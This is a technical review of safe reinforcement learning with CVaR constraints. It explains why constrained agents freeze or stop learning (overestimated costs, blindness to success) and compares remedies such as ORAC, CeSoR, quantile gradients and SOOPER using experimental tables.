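Some agents in the earlier experiments lost return because they hardly moved. Constrained Doggo robots got almost no return, and the robot trained with WCSAC stayed motionless in simulations for the off-policy TRC study. An agent that stands still usually meets its cost limit, but it stops collecting experience that could lead to a better policy. This can happen because the agent overestimates the cost of a safe route and never tries it, or because it learns only from its worst episodes and discards the successful ones.

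### Overestimated costs that stay uncorrected

Training tends to correct a cost estimate that is too low, but not one that is too high. Suppose the cost limit is 5 and two routes to a goal each have a true cost of 4. If the critic estimates 2 for the first route, the agent takes it and incurs the true cost, and the estimate rises to 4. If the critic estimates 8 for the second route, the agent avoids it, so it collects no new data there and the estimate stays at 8.

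A CVaR constraint adds another way to make this error, because a critic can estimate the mean cost correctly and still overestimate the spread. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a Gaussian critic that predicts a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.3 gives a CVaR of about 8, even if the route's true cost is always 4.

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, observed a similar error in Island Navigation, a grid world where the agent has to cross an island to reach a goal. Stepping into water ends the episode with a penalty. They trained DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, on four maps with different start, goal and water positions. Its value estimates became low everywhere, even far from the water, and the agent ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start.

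Mani and colleagues gave the agent the distance to the nearest water as an extra input. Its estimates were then low beside the water and high elsewhere, and it learned to reach the goal. The original agent's input already contained this information, because it included the whole grid, but the agent had failed to learn it.

The Island Navigation experiment had no cost limit, because its penalty was part of the reward. Another of their experiments had one and used CSC, an algorithm that blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high. Starting with a higher multiplier $\lambda$ led to fewer failures during training but a lower final return. The constraint can't have required the lower return, because the starting value of $\lambda$ doesn't affect which policies the constraint allows.

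### Blindness to success

Learning can also stop when the cost estimates are accurate. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents whose objective is the CVaR of return, meaning the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. These agents have no separate safety cost. The standard algorithm for this objective runs a batch of $N$ episodes and finds the return $q$ at the edge of the worst share $\alpha$. It then changes the policy in the direction

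$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le q} (R_i - q)\,\nabla \log \pi(\text{actions in episode } i).$$

The factor $R_i - q$ is never positive, so the update can only make the actions in bad episodes less likely. Episodes with returns above $q$ have no effect on the update, however good they are.

In a batch of 20 episodes with $\alpha = 0.1$, only the worst two count. The agent can take a short path where a guard sometimes demands a large payment, take a long safe path, or wander until time runs out, which gives a return of −32. If the agent meets the guard in the two worst episodes and gets returns of −40 and −60, then $q$ is −40 and the update discourages the actions that led to −60. The agent gradually learns to avoid the short path.

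Suppose in a later batch the agent wanders in 12 episodes and takes the long path in the other 8, for a return of −8 each. The two worst returns are both −32, so $q$ is −32 and both factors are zero. The policy doesn't change, even though 40% of the episodes reached the goal.

Greenberg and colleagues call this problem blindness to success. They say that a policy has a $\beta$-tail barrier if the worst share $\beta$ of its episodes all have the same return. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.6 if the batch is typical. They prove that when $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$, the probability of escaping within $n$ updates is at most

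$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta - \alpha)^2}.$$

The agent can escape only if a batch contains so few of the identical episodes that they don't fill the worst share $\alpha$. With 20 episodes per batch, this happens about once in 3 million updates when $\beta = 0.6$ and about once in 41 updates when $\beta = 0.25$. It is rarer with larger batches, because the proportions in each batch are closer to the true ones. With $N = 400$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the chance of escaping at any point in a million updates is less than one in 10 million.

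The problem appeared in the Guarded Maze, where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and imposes an average penalty of 32. Early in training, the standard algorithm took the long path in about 10% of episodes. This share rose to as much as 50% as it learned to avoid the guard, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%, and the agent never learned to prefer the long path.

CeSoR, the proposed remedy, starts training at $\alpha = 1$, so that every episode counts, and lowers $\alpha$ to its target over the first 80% of training. It also runs more episodes under dangerous conditions, such as a guard who is present more often or charges more. CeSoR learned the long path. When $\alpha$ was lowered gradually without the extra danger, the agent preferred the short path. Adding danger without changing $\alpha$ did not remove the blindness.

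Another of their tasks shows how much this kind of training failure can worsen average performance. The agent rents servers to handle user requests, which surge suddenly in about one episode in 72. CeSoR's average cost was 7% above a risk-neutral agent's and 33% below the standard CVaR algorithm's. The standard algorithm's average cost was therefore about 60% above the risk-neutral agent's. Nearly nine-tenths of that extra cost was avoidable, because CeSoR also had a better CVaR than the standard algorithm. Some of the improvement probably came from training on surges more often, not just from learning from successes.

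The theorem doesn't carry over directly to agents with a cost constraint. These agents maximise average return and apply CVaR only to their safety cost, so successful episodes still count towards the reward part of the update. For a parked robot with no safety cost, the cost part would be zero, but the reward part could still push the robot to move. Successes lose their influence only when the cost part dominates, which can happen if $\lambda$ is very large, or while a trust-region method is over its cost limit and leaves reward out of the update.

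### GuardedMaze with a cost limit

McCarthy and colleagues adapted the maze to test cost constraints. In their version, GuardedMaze, the short path has a safety cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. The agent can't see whether there is a guard. The cost limit is $d = 5$ and the risk level is $\alpha = 0.05$.

| | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.05 | Meets an expected-cost limit of 5 | Meets a CVaR limit of 5 |
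|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short path, guard probability 0.15 | 4.7 | 20 | yes | no |
| Short path, guard probability 0.1 | 3.8 | 20 | yes | no |
| Long path | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Never reaching the goal | 0 if it avoids both cost blocks | 0 | yes | yes |

The agent loses 1 point per step for the first 32 steps and gains 16 for reaching the goal. An agent that never reaches the goal has a return of −32, while one that reaches it by any route has a return of at least −16. The CVaR constraint requires an agent to give up the difference in return between the short path and the long one. An agent that takes neither path loses at least 16 more points.

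SAC-Lagrangian, the risk-neutral baseline, took the short path in every run, as it should. WCSAC learned the long path in six of ten runs with a guard probability of 0.15, and in three of ten with a probability of 0.1. McCarthy and colleagues describe WCSAC agents that got stuck and took neither path. They infer from the agents' behaviour that this happened because the agents overestimated the long path's cost. Comparing the cost critic's estimate for the long path with the true value of 4 would test this.

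It would also help to train a risk-neutral agent in the same maze with the short path walled off, to see how hard the long path is to find without any risk aversion. If that agent also failed to find it in several runs, caution would explain less of WCSAC's difficulty.

The lower success rate at a guard probability of 0.1 may come from misleading early experience. An agent has a 35% chance of crossing ten times without meeting a guard, compared with 20% at a probability of 0.15. The agent may therefore settle more firmly on the short path before having to abandon it.

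GuardedMaze can also produce a flat tail like the one in Greenberg and colleagues' theorem, but in cost instead of return. Suppose an agent takes the short path in a share $p$ of episodes and the long path in the rest, with a guard probability of 0.15. As long as $p$ is at least one-third, the worst 5% of episodes all include a meeting with the guard, so the CVaR is 20. Reducing $p$ from 1 to one-third removes two-thirds of these meetings but doesn't lower the CVaR. Below one-third, the CVaR is $4 + 48p$, and the agent stays within the limit only if it takes the short path in at most 2% of episodes.

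An algorithm that calculates CVaR from complete episodes would therefore get no credit for the first two-thirds of the improvement. WCSAC can avoid this problem because its critic estimates a separate CVaR for each action, which should be 20 for heading to the short path and 4 for heading to the long path. This works only if the critic has learned the long path's cost, because an overestimate would still keep the agent away from that path.

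### How ORAC explores

ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic), McCarthy and colleagues' own algorithm, explores where its critics disagree. It trains several critics from different random starting points. They tend to agree about situations that the agent has met often and to disagree about unfamiliar ones. ORAC uses this disagreement to calculate an upper confidence bound on reward and a lower confidence bound on cost:

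$$U = \mu_R + \beta_R\,\sigma_R, \qquad L_k = \mu_k - \beta_C\,\sigma_k.$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of two reward critics' estimates. For each quantile $k$ of the cost distribution, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost critics' estimates. $L$ is an optimistic CVaR, the average of the lowered quantiles over the worst share $\alpha$. The constants $\beta_R$ and $\beta_C$ set the degree of optimism and are 3 and 2 in GuardedMaze.

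Suppose the two cost critics have little data on the long path and estimate its CVaR at 6 and 10, differing by the same amount at every quantile. The mean is 8, which is over the limit of 5, but the optimistic value is 8 − 2 × 2 = 4, which is within it. The critics have much more data on the short path and estimate its CVaR at 19 and 21, so its optimistic value is 20 − 2 × 1 = 18. ORAC can therefore try the long path but still avoids the short one.

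It also changes how heavily cost counts during exploration. Instead of $\lambda$, it uses

$$\bar\lambda = \max\big(0,\ \lambda - (d - L)\big).$$

In the example, this weight is $\lambda - 1$ for the long path (if $\lambda$ is at least 1) and $\lambda + 13$ for the short one. At each step, ORAC shifts the agent's average action in the direction that most increases $U - \bar\lambda L$. The maximum shift shrinks to zero during training. ORAC uses the shifted policy only to collect data and trains the final policy with the ordinary WCSAC updates.

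This method can't correct an overestimate that all the critics share. If both critics had estimated the long path at 8, the optimistic value would also be 8. The critics learn from the same stored steps, so they can make the same errors.

### ORAC's results

In GuardedMaze, ORAC found the long path much more often than WCSAC.

| Guard probability | WCSAC: runs that found the long path | ORAC: runs that found it | WCSAC: average steps | ORAC: average steps |
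|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 308,000 | 230,000 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 425,000 | 263,000 |

With only ten runs per agent in each row, neither row is conclusive alone. If the two algorithms were equally good, a difference this large would appear about 9% of the time in the first row and 7% in the second. Across both rows, ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9 of 20, a difference that would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

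The step counts overstate ORAC's advantage in speed because they include each failed run as 500,000 steps. Among successful runs at a guard probability of 0.15, WCSAC took about 180,000 steps on average and ORAC 230,000. At 0.1, WCSAC took about 250,000 and ORAC 204,000. Fewer of ORAC's runs got stuck, which is a clearer advantage than its speed.

McCarthy and colleagues also made the long path easier to find by adding a reward bonus of 1 in the maze's upper right corner. In early experiments, agents had got stuck in that corner and hadn't explored the long path enough. Both algorithms received the bonus in the reported runs, so it doesn't obviously favour ORAC, but their success rates might be lower without it. WCSAC's exploration also depends on how it estimates CVaR. The fixed-$\nu$ version that the same team used in Safety-Gymnasium never found the long path in GuardedMaze.

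ORAC's gains over WCSAC were much smaller in Safety-Gymnasium. The standard errors below treat the reported spreads as standard deviations across ten runs.

| Task and risk level | ORAC's return | Gain over WCSAC | Standard error of the gain | ORAC's CVaR (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 34.2 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 8.9 (10) |
| PointGoal1, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 32.8 | +0.7 | 0.9 | 10.0 (10) |
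| PointButton1, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 13.9 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 9.6 (10) |
| PointButton1, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 11.2 | +1.1 | 1.5 | 12.7 (10) |
| CityLearn, $\alpha = 0.05$ | −1,299.3 | +118.3 | 42 | 702.8 (720) |

None of the four Safety-Gymnasium differences clearly exceeds the variation between runs. McCarthy and colleagues call the gain on PointButton1 at $\alpha = 0.25$ significant, but it is smaller than its standard error, and ORAC exceeded the CVaR limit by more than WCSAC did. On PointGoal1, ORAC had little room to improve because WCSAC's return was already close to SAC-Lagrangian's. PointGoal1 also rewards every bit of progress towards the goal, so an agent is less likely to get stuck there than in GuardedMaze, which rewards progress only at the end or through the added bonus.

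ORAC's results on PointButton1 also depend on the degree of optimism. McCarthy and colleagues tried two other values each of $\beta_C$ and $\beta_R$ at $\alpha = 0.5$, with four runs per setting. All the returns were between 13.6 and 14.0, but only the main setting met the CVaR limit. The others had CVaRs between 10.3 and 14.3.

The CityLearn gain from better exploration is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It closes about 15% of the gap in return between WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian. ORAC also performed better than WCSAC during power outages, the rare events that the constraint was meant to address. It broke the temperature limit in 65% of outage steps, compared with 70% for WCSAC, and left 63% of the energy demand unmet, compared with 66%.

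*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that maximises the CVaR of return. The agent is optimistic about actions it has rarely tried and becomes more cautious as it gathers evidence. For an action tried $n$ times, the method treats the worst fraction $c/\sqrt{n}$ of outcomes as the best possible outcome. With $c = 0.5$, this replaces the worst 25% of outcomes after four tries but only the worst 2.5% after 400. In simulations of machine replacement, diabetes treatment and HIV treatment, the method found good CVaR policies faster than simpler exploration did.

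### Learning from more of the episodes

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, address blindness to success without changing the risk level or the environment. The CVaR of return is the average of all the quantiles below $\alpha$, and an agent can learn quantiles step by step from every episode, much as an ordinary critic learns averages. Their objective is

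$$(1 - \omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha + \omega \times \text{average quantile below } \alpha.$$

The two terms have the same value, so the weight $\omega$ changes only how the agent learns. The first term uses the standard update, which discards good episodes. The second compares the outcome of each action with the return predicted at a given quantile, so an action that turns out better than predicted becomes more likely. Luo and Delage don't prove that the quantile updates converge to the best policy from any starting point.

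The experiments used ten runs per agent and only 20 episodes per update. In a maze with a random reward on the short path, the standard CVaR algorithm failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the proposed method quickly learned to take the long path. A competing method that caps high returns also earned good returns, but some of its runs didn't settle on the long path.

Luo and Delage's other two tasks test more cleanly for unnecessary loss because the random rewards they add average zero, so avoiding them should require little or no loss of average return. In LunarLander, a spacecraft that lands on the right half of the ground gets a random bonus or penalty. In InvertedPendulum, the random reward applies when the cart moves too far to the right. Their agent earned high returns in both tasks while mostly avoiding the noisy region. The standard CVaR algorithm learned more slowly, although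 it avoided the noise in InvertedPendulum.

These experiments have no separate safety cost, so they don't show that the method would recover return under a CVaR cost limit. The method might help most where a large $\lambda$ makes the cost term dominate the update, but the agent would need to combine quantile updates for cost with ordinary updates for average return.

### Entropy bonuses and robots that freeze

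A bonus for random actions is another common way to encourage exploration. Kim, Heo and Oh warn in *SafeTAC* that an agent that focuses on safety without exploring enough can learn to stay in one place. Their algorithm combines a CVaR constraint with a bonus for Tsallis entropy, a family of measures of randomness that includes the one used in SAC and WCSAC. The SAC and WCSAC measure keeps some probability on every action, including pointless ones that could put a robot in a position it can't recover from. Other Tsallis entropies let the agent drop such actions and still choose randomly among promising ones.

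SafeTAC also lets the policy be a mixture of several Gaussians instead of one. If a hazard is straight ahead, one part of the mixture could steer left and another right, while a single broad Gaussian might put most of its probability on driving forward. Kim, Heo and Oh report almost no constraint violations in navigation tests in simulation and with a real robot. These tests don't show how much return the entropy bonus recovered, because SafeTAC also uses a different policy update and different targets for its cost critic.

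An entropy bonus alone doesn't reliably prevent freezing. WCSAC has one and still got stuck in GuardedMaze. One reason may be that the bonus varies individual actions, while a detour needs many unusual actions in a row. If a detour needs ten such actions and the agent takes each with probability 0.2, it will complete the detour about once in 10 million attempts. ORAC's shifts are more likely to add up to a detour because they consistently point towards actions with promising estimates.

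### Violations during training

Some of these remedies improve the final policy by exposing the agent to more danger while it learns. CeSoR deliberately begins training without risk aversion and then seeks out the conditions that cause the worst episodes. This is reasonable in a simulator but could be unacceptable on a real robot. Keramati and colleagues likewise recommend their method for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

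ORAC's effect on violations during training is less clear. On PointGoal1, its cost was lower than WCSAC's in tests early in training, but those tests probably used the deployment policy rather than the more exploratory policy that collects the data. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration.

Mani and colleagues' remedy, by contrast, both raised return and lowered safety cost during training. They use the agent's past episodes to train an extra network that predicts how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state, and they add the prediction to the agent's input. For a state next to a hazard, the network might put most of the probability on one step, and for a state in open space, on the longest distance it considers. The table shows average results from five runs with an expected-cost limit of 10. CPO is familiar from Safety Gym, and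 TRPO-PID uses a PID multiplier. SauteRL adds the remaining budget to the agent's input, and CRPO alternates between updates for reward and updates for cost.

| Algorithm | PointGoal1: return without → with prediction | PointGoal1: unsafe steps per 1,000 in training | PointButton1: return without → with prediction | PointButton1: unsafe steps per 1,000 in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6.25 → 11.63 | 16.1 → 14.9 | 0.91 → 2.21 | 16.4 → 15.3 |
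| TRPO-PID | 2.96 → 7.31 | 10.9 → 10.7 | 0.15 → 1.38 | 11.3 → 10.8 |
| SauteRL | 3.63 → 4.46 | 10.8 → 10.5 | −1.45 → −1.01 | 10.9 → 10.4 |
| CRPO | 7.49 → 10.49 | 15.8 → 15.1 | 1.47 → 3.12 | 15.8 → 15.3 |

On PointGoal1, CPO's gain is three times its standard error, TRPO-PID's is 2.5 times, and SauteRL's is less than one standard error. The network predicts from the agent's own observations, so its prediction doesn't change the best achievable return. If the improved agents' final policies met the limit, the original CPO and TRPO-PID agents must therefore have lost return through training. The reductions in unsafe steps were modest, and the improved agents still averaged more than 10 unsafe steps per 1,000 over training.

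The prediction helped most when it was trained on episodes from many past policies. Training it only on the current policy's episodes helped less, and a simple estimate of the current policy's risk didn't help at all. This fits the idea that agents become too cautious when they stop visiting safe places, since older episodes preserve evidence about those places.

A previously trained safe policy can limit violations more directly. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, and uses it as a fallback. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far in an episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the cautious policy takes over after the next action. The agent can explore while this sum is below the budget, and otherwise the cautious policy takes control.

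Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 12. If the pessimistic estimate of future cost is 9, the sum is 21 and exploration continues. If the estimate is 14, the sum is 26 and the cautious policy takes over. (SOOPER also discounts later costs, which this example leaves out.)

Pessimism alone could leave the agent stuck with the cautious policy, because it would never collect the data needed to lower an overly high estimate. SOOPER therefore learns a model of the environment and gives the agent a bonus for going where the model is uncertain. The agent trains in this model. When it hands control to the cautious policy, the episode ends and the agent is credited with a pessimistic estimate of the return that policy would earn from there, so it has a reason to find routes that earn more without triggering the fallback. As the model improves, the estimates become less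 pessimistic and the agent can explore further.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER satisfies an expected-cost constraint in every training episode and converges to an optimal policy. The proof requires a safe fallback, a model with reliable uncertainty estimates, and fairly smooth dynamics and costs. In experiments with five runs per task, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks where the real dynamics differed from the simulator's. Its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the limit. On a physical scale-model race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward while staying within the limit.

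In some systems standing still is dangerous, so the agent needs a fallback other than stopping. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, studied two such systems, a drone and a cart balancing a pole. They first trained a safety policy in simulation, then let it take over whenever its critics estimated that the risk was too high. The critics can average just the worst 10% of predicted outcomes, much like a CVaR estimate. The agent still explored a substantial part of the range of goals and made very few mistakes.

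SOOPER limits average cost, and the drone's safety policy is designed to prevent every failure, so neither study measures how much a fallback would reduce the return lost to a tail constraint.
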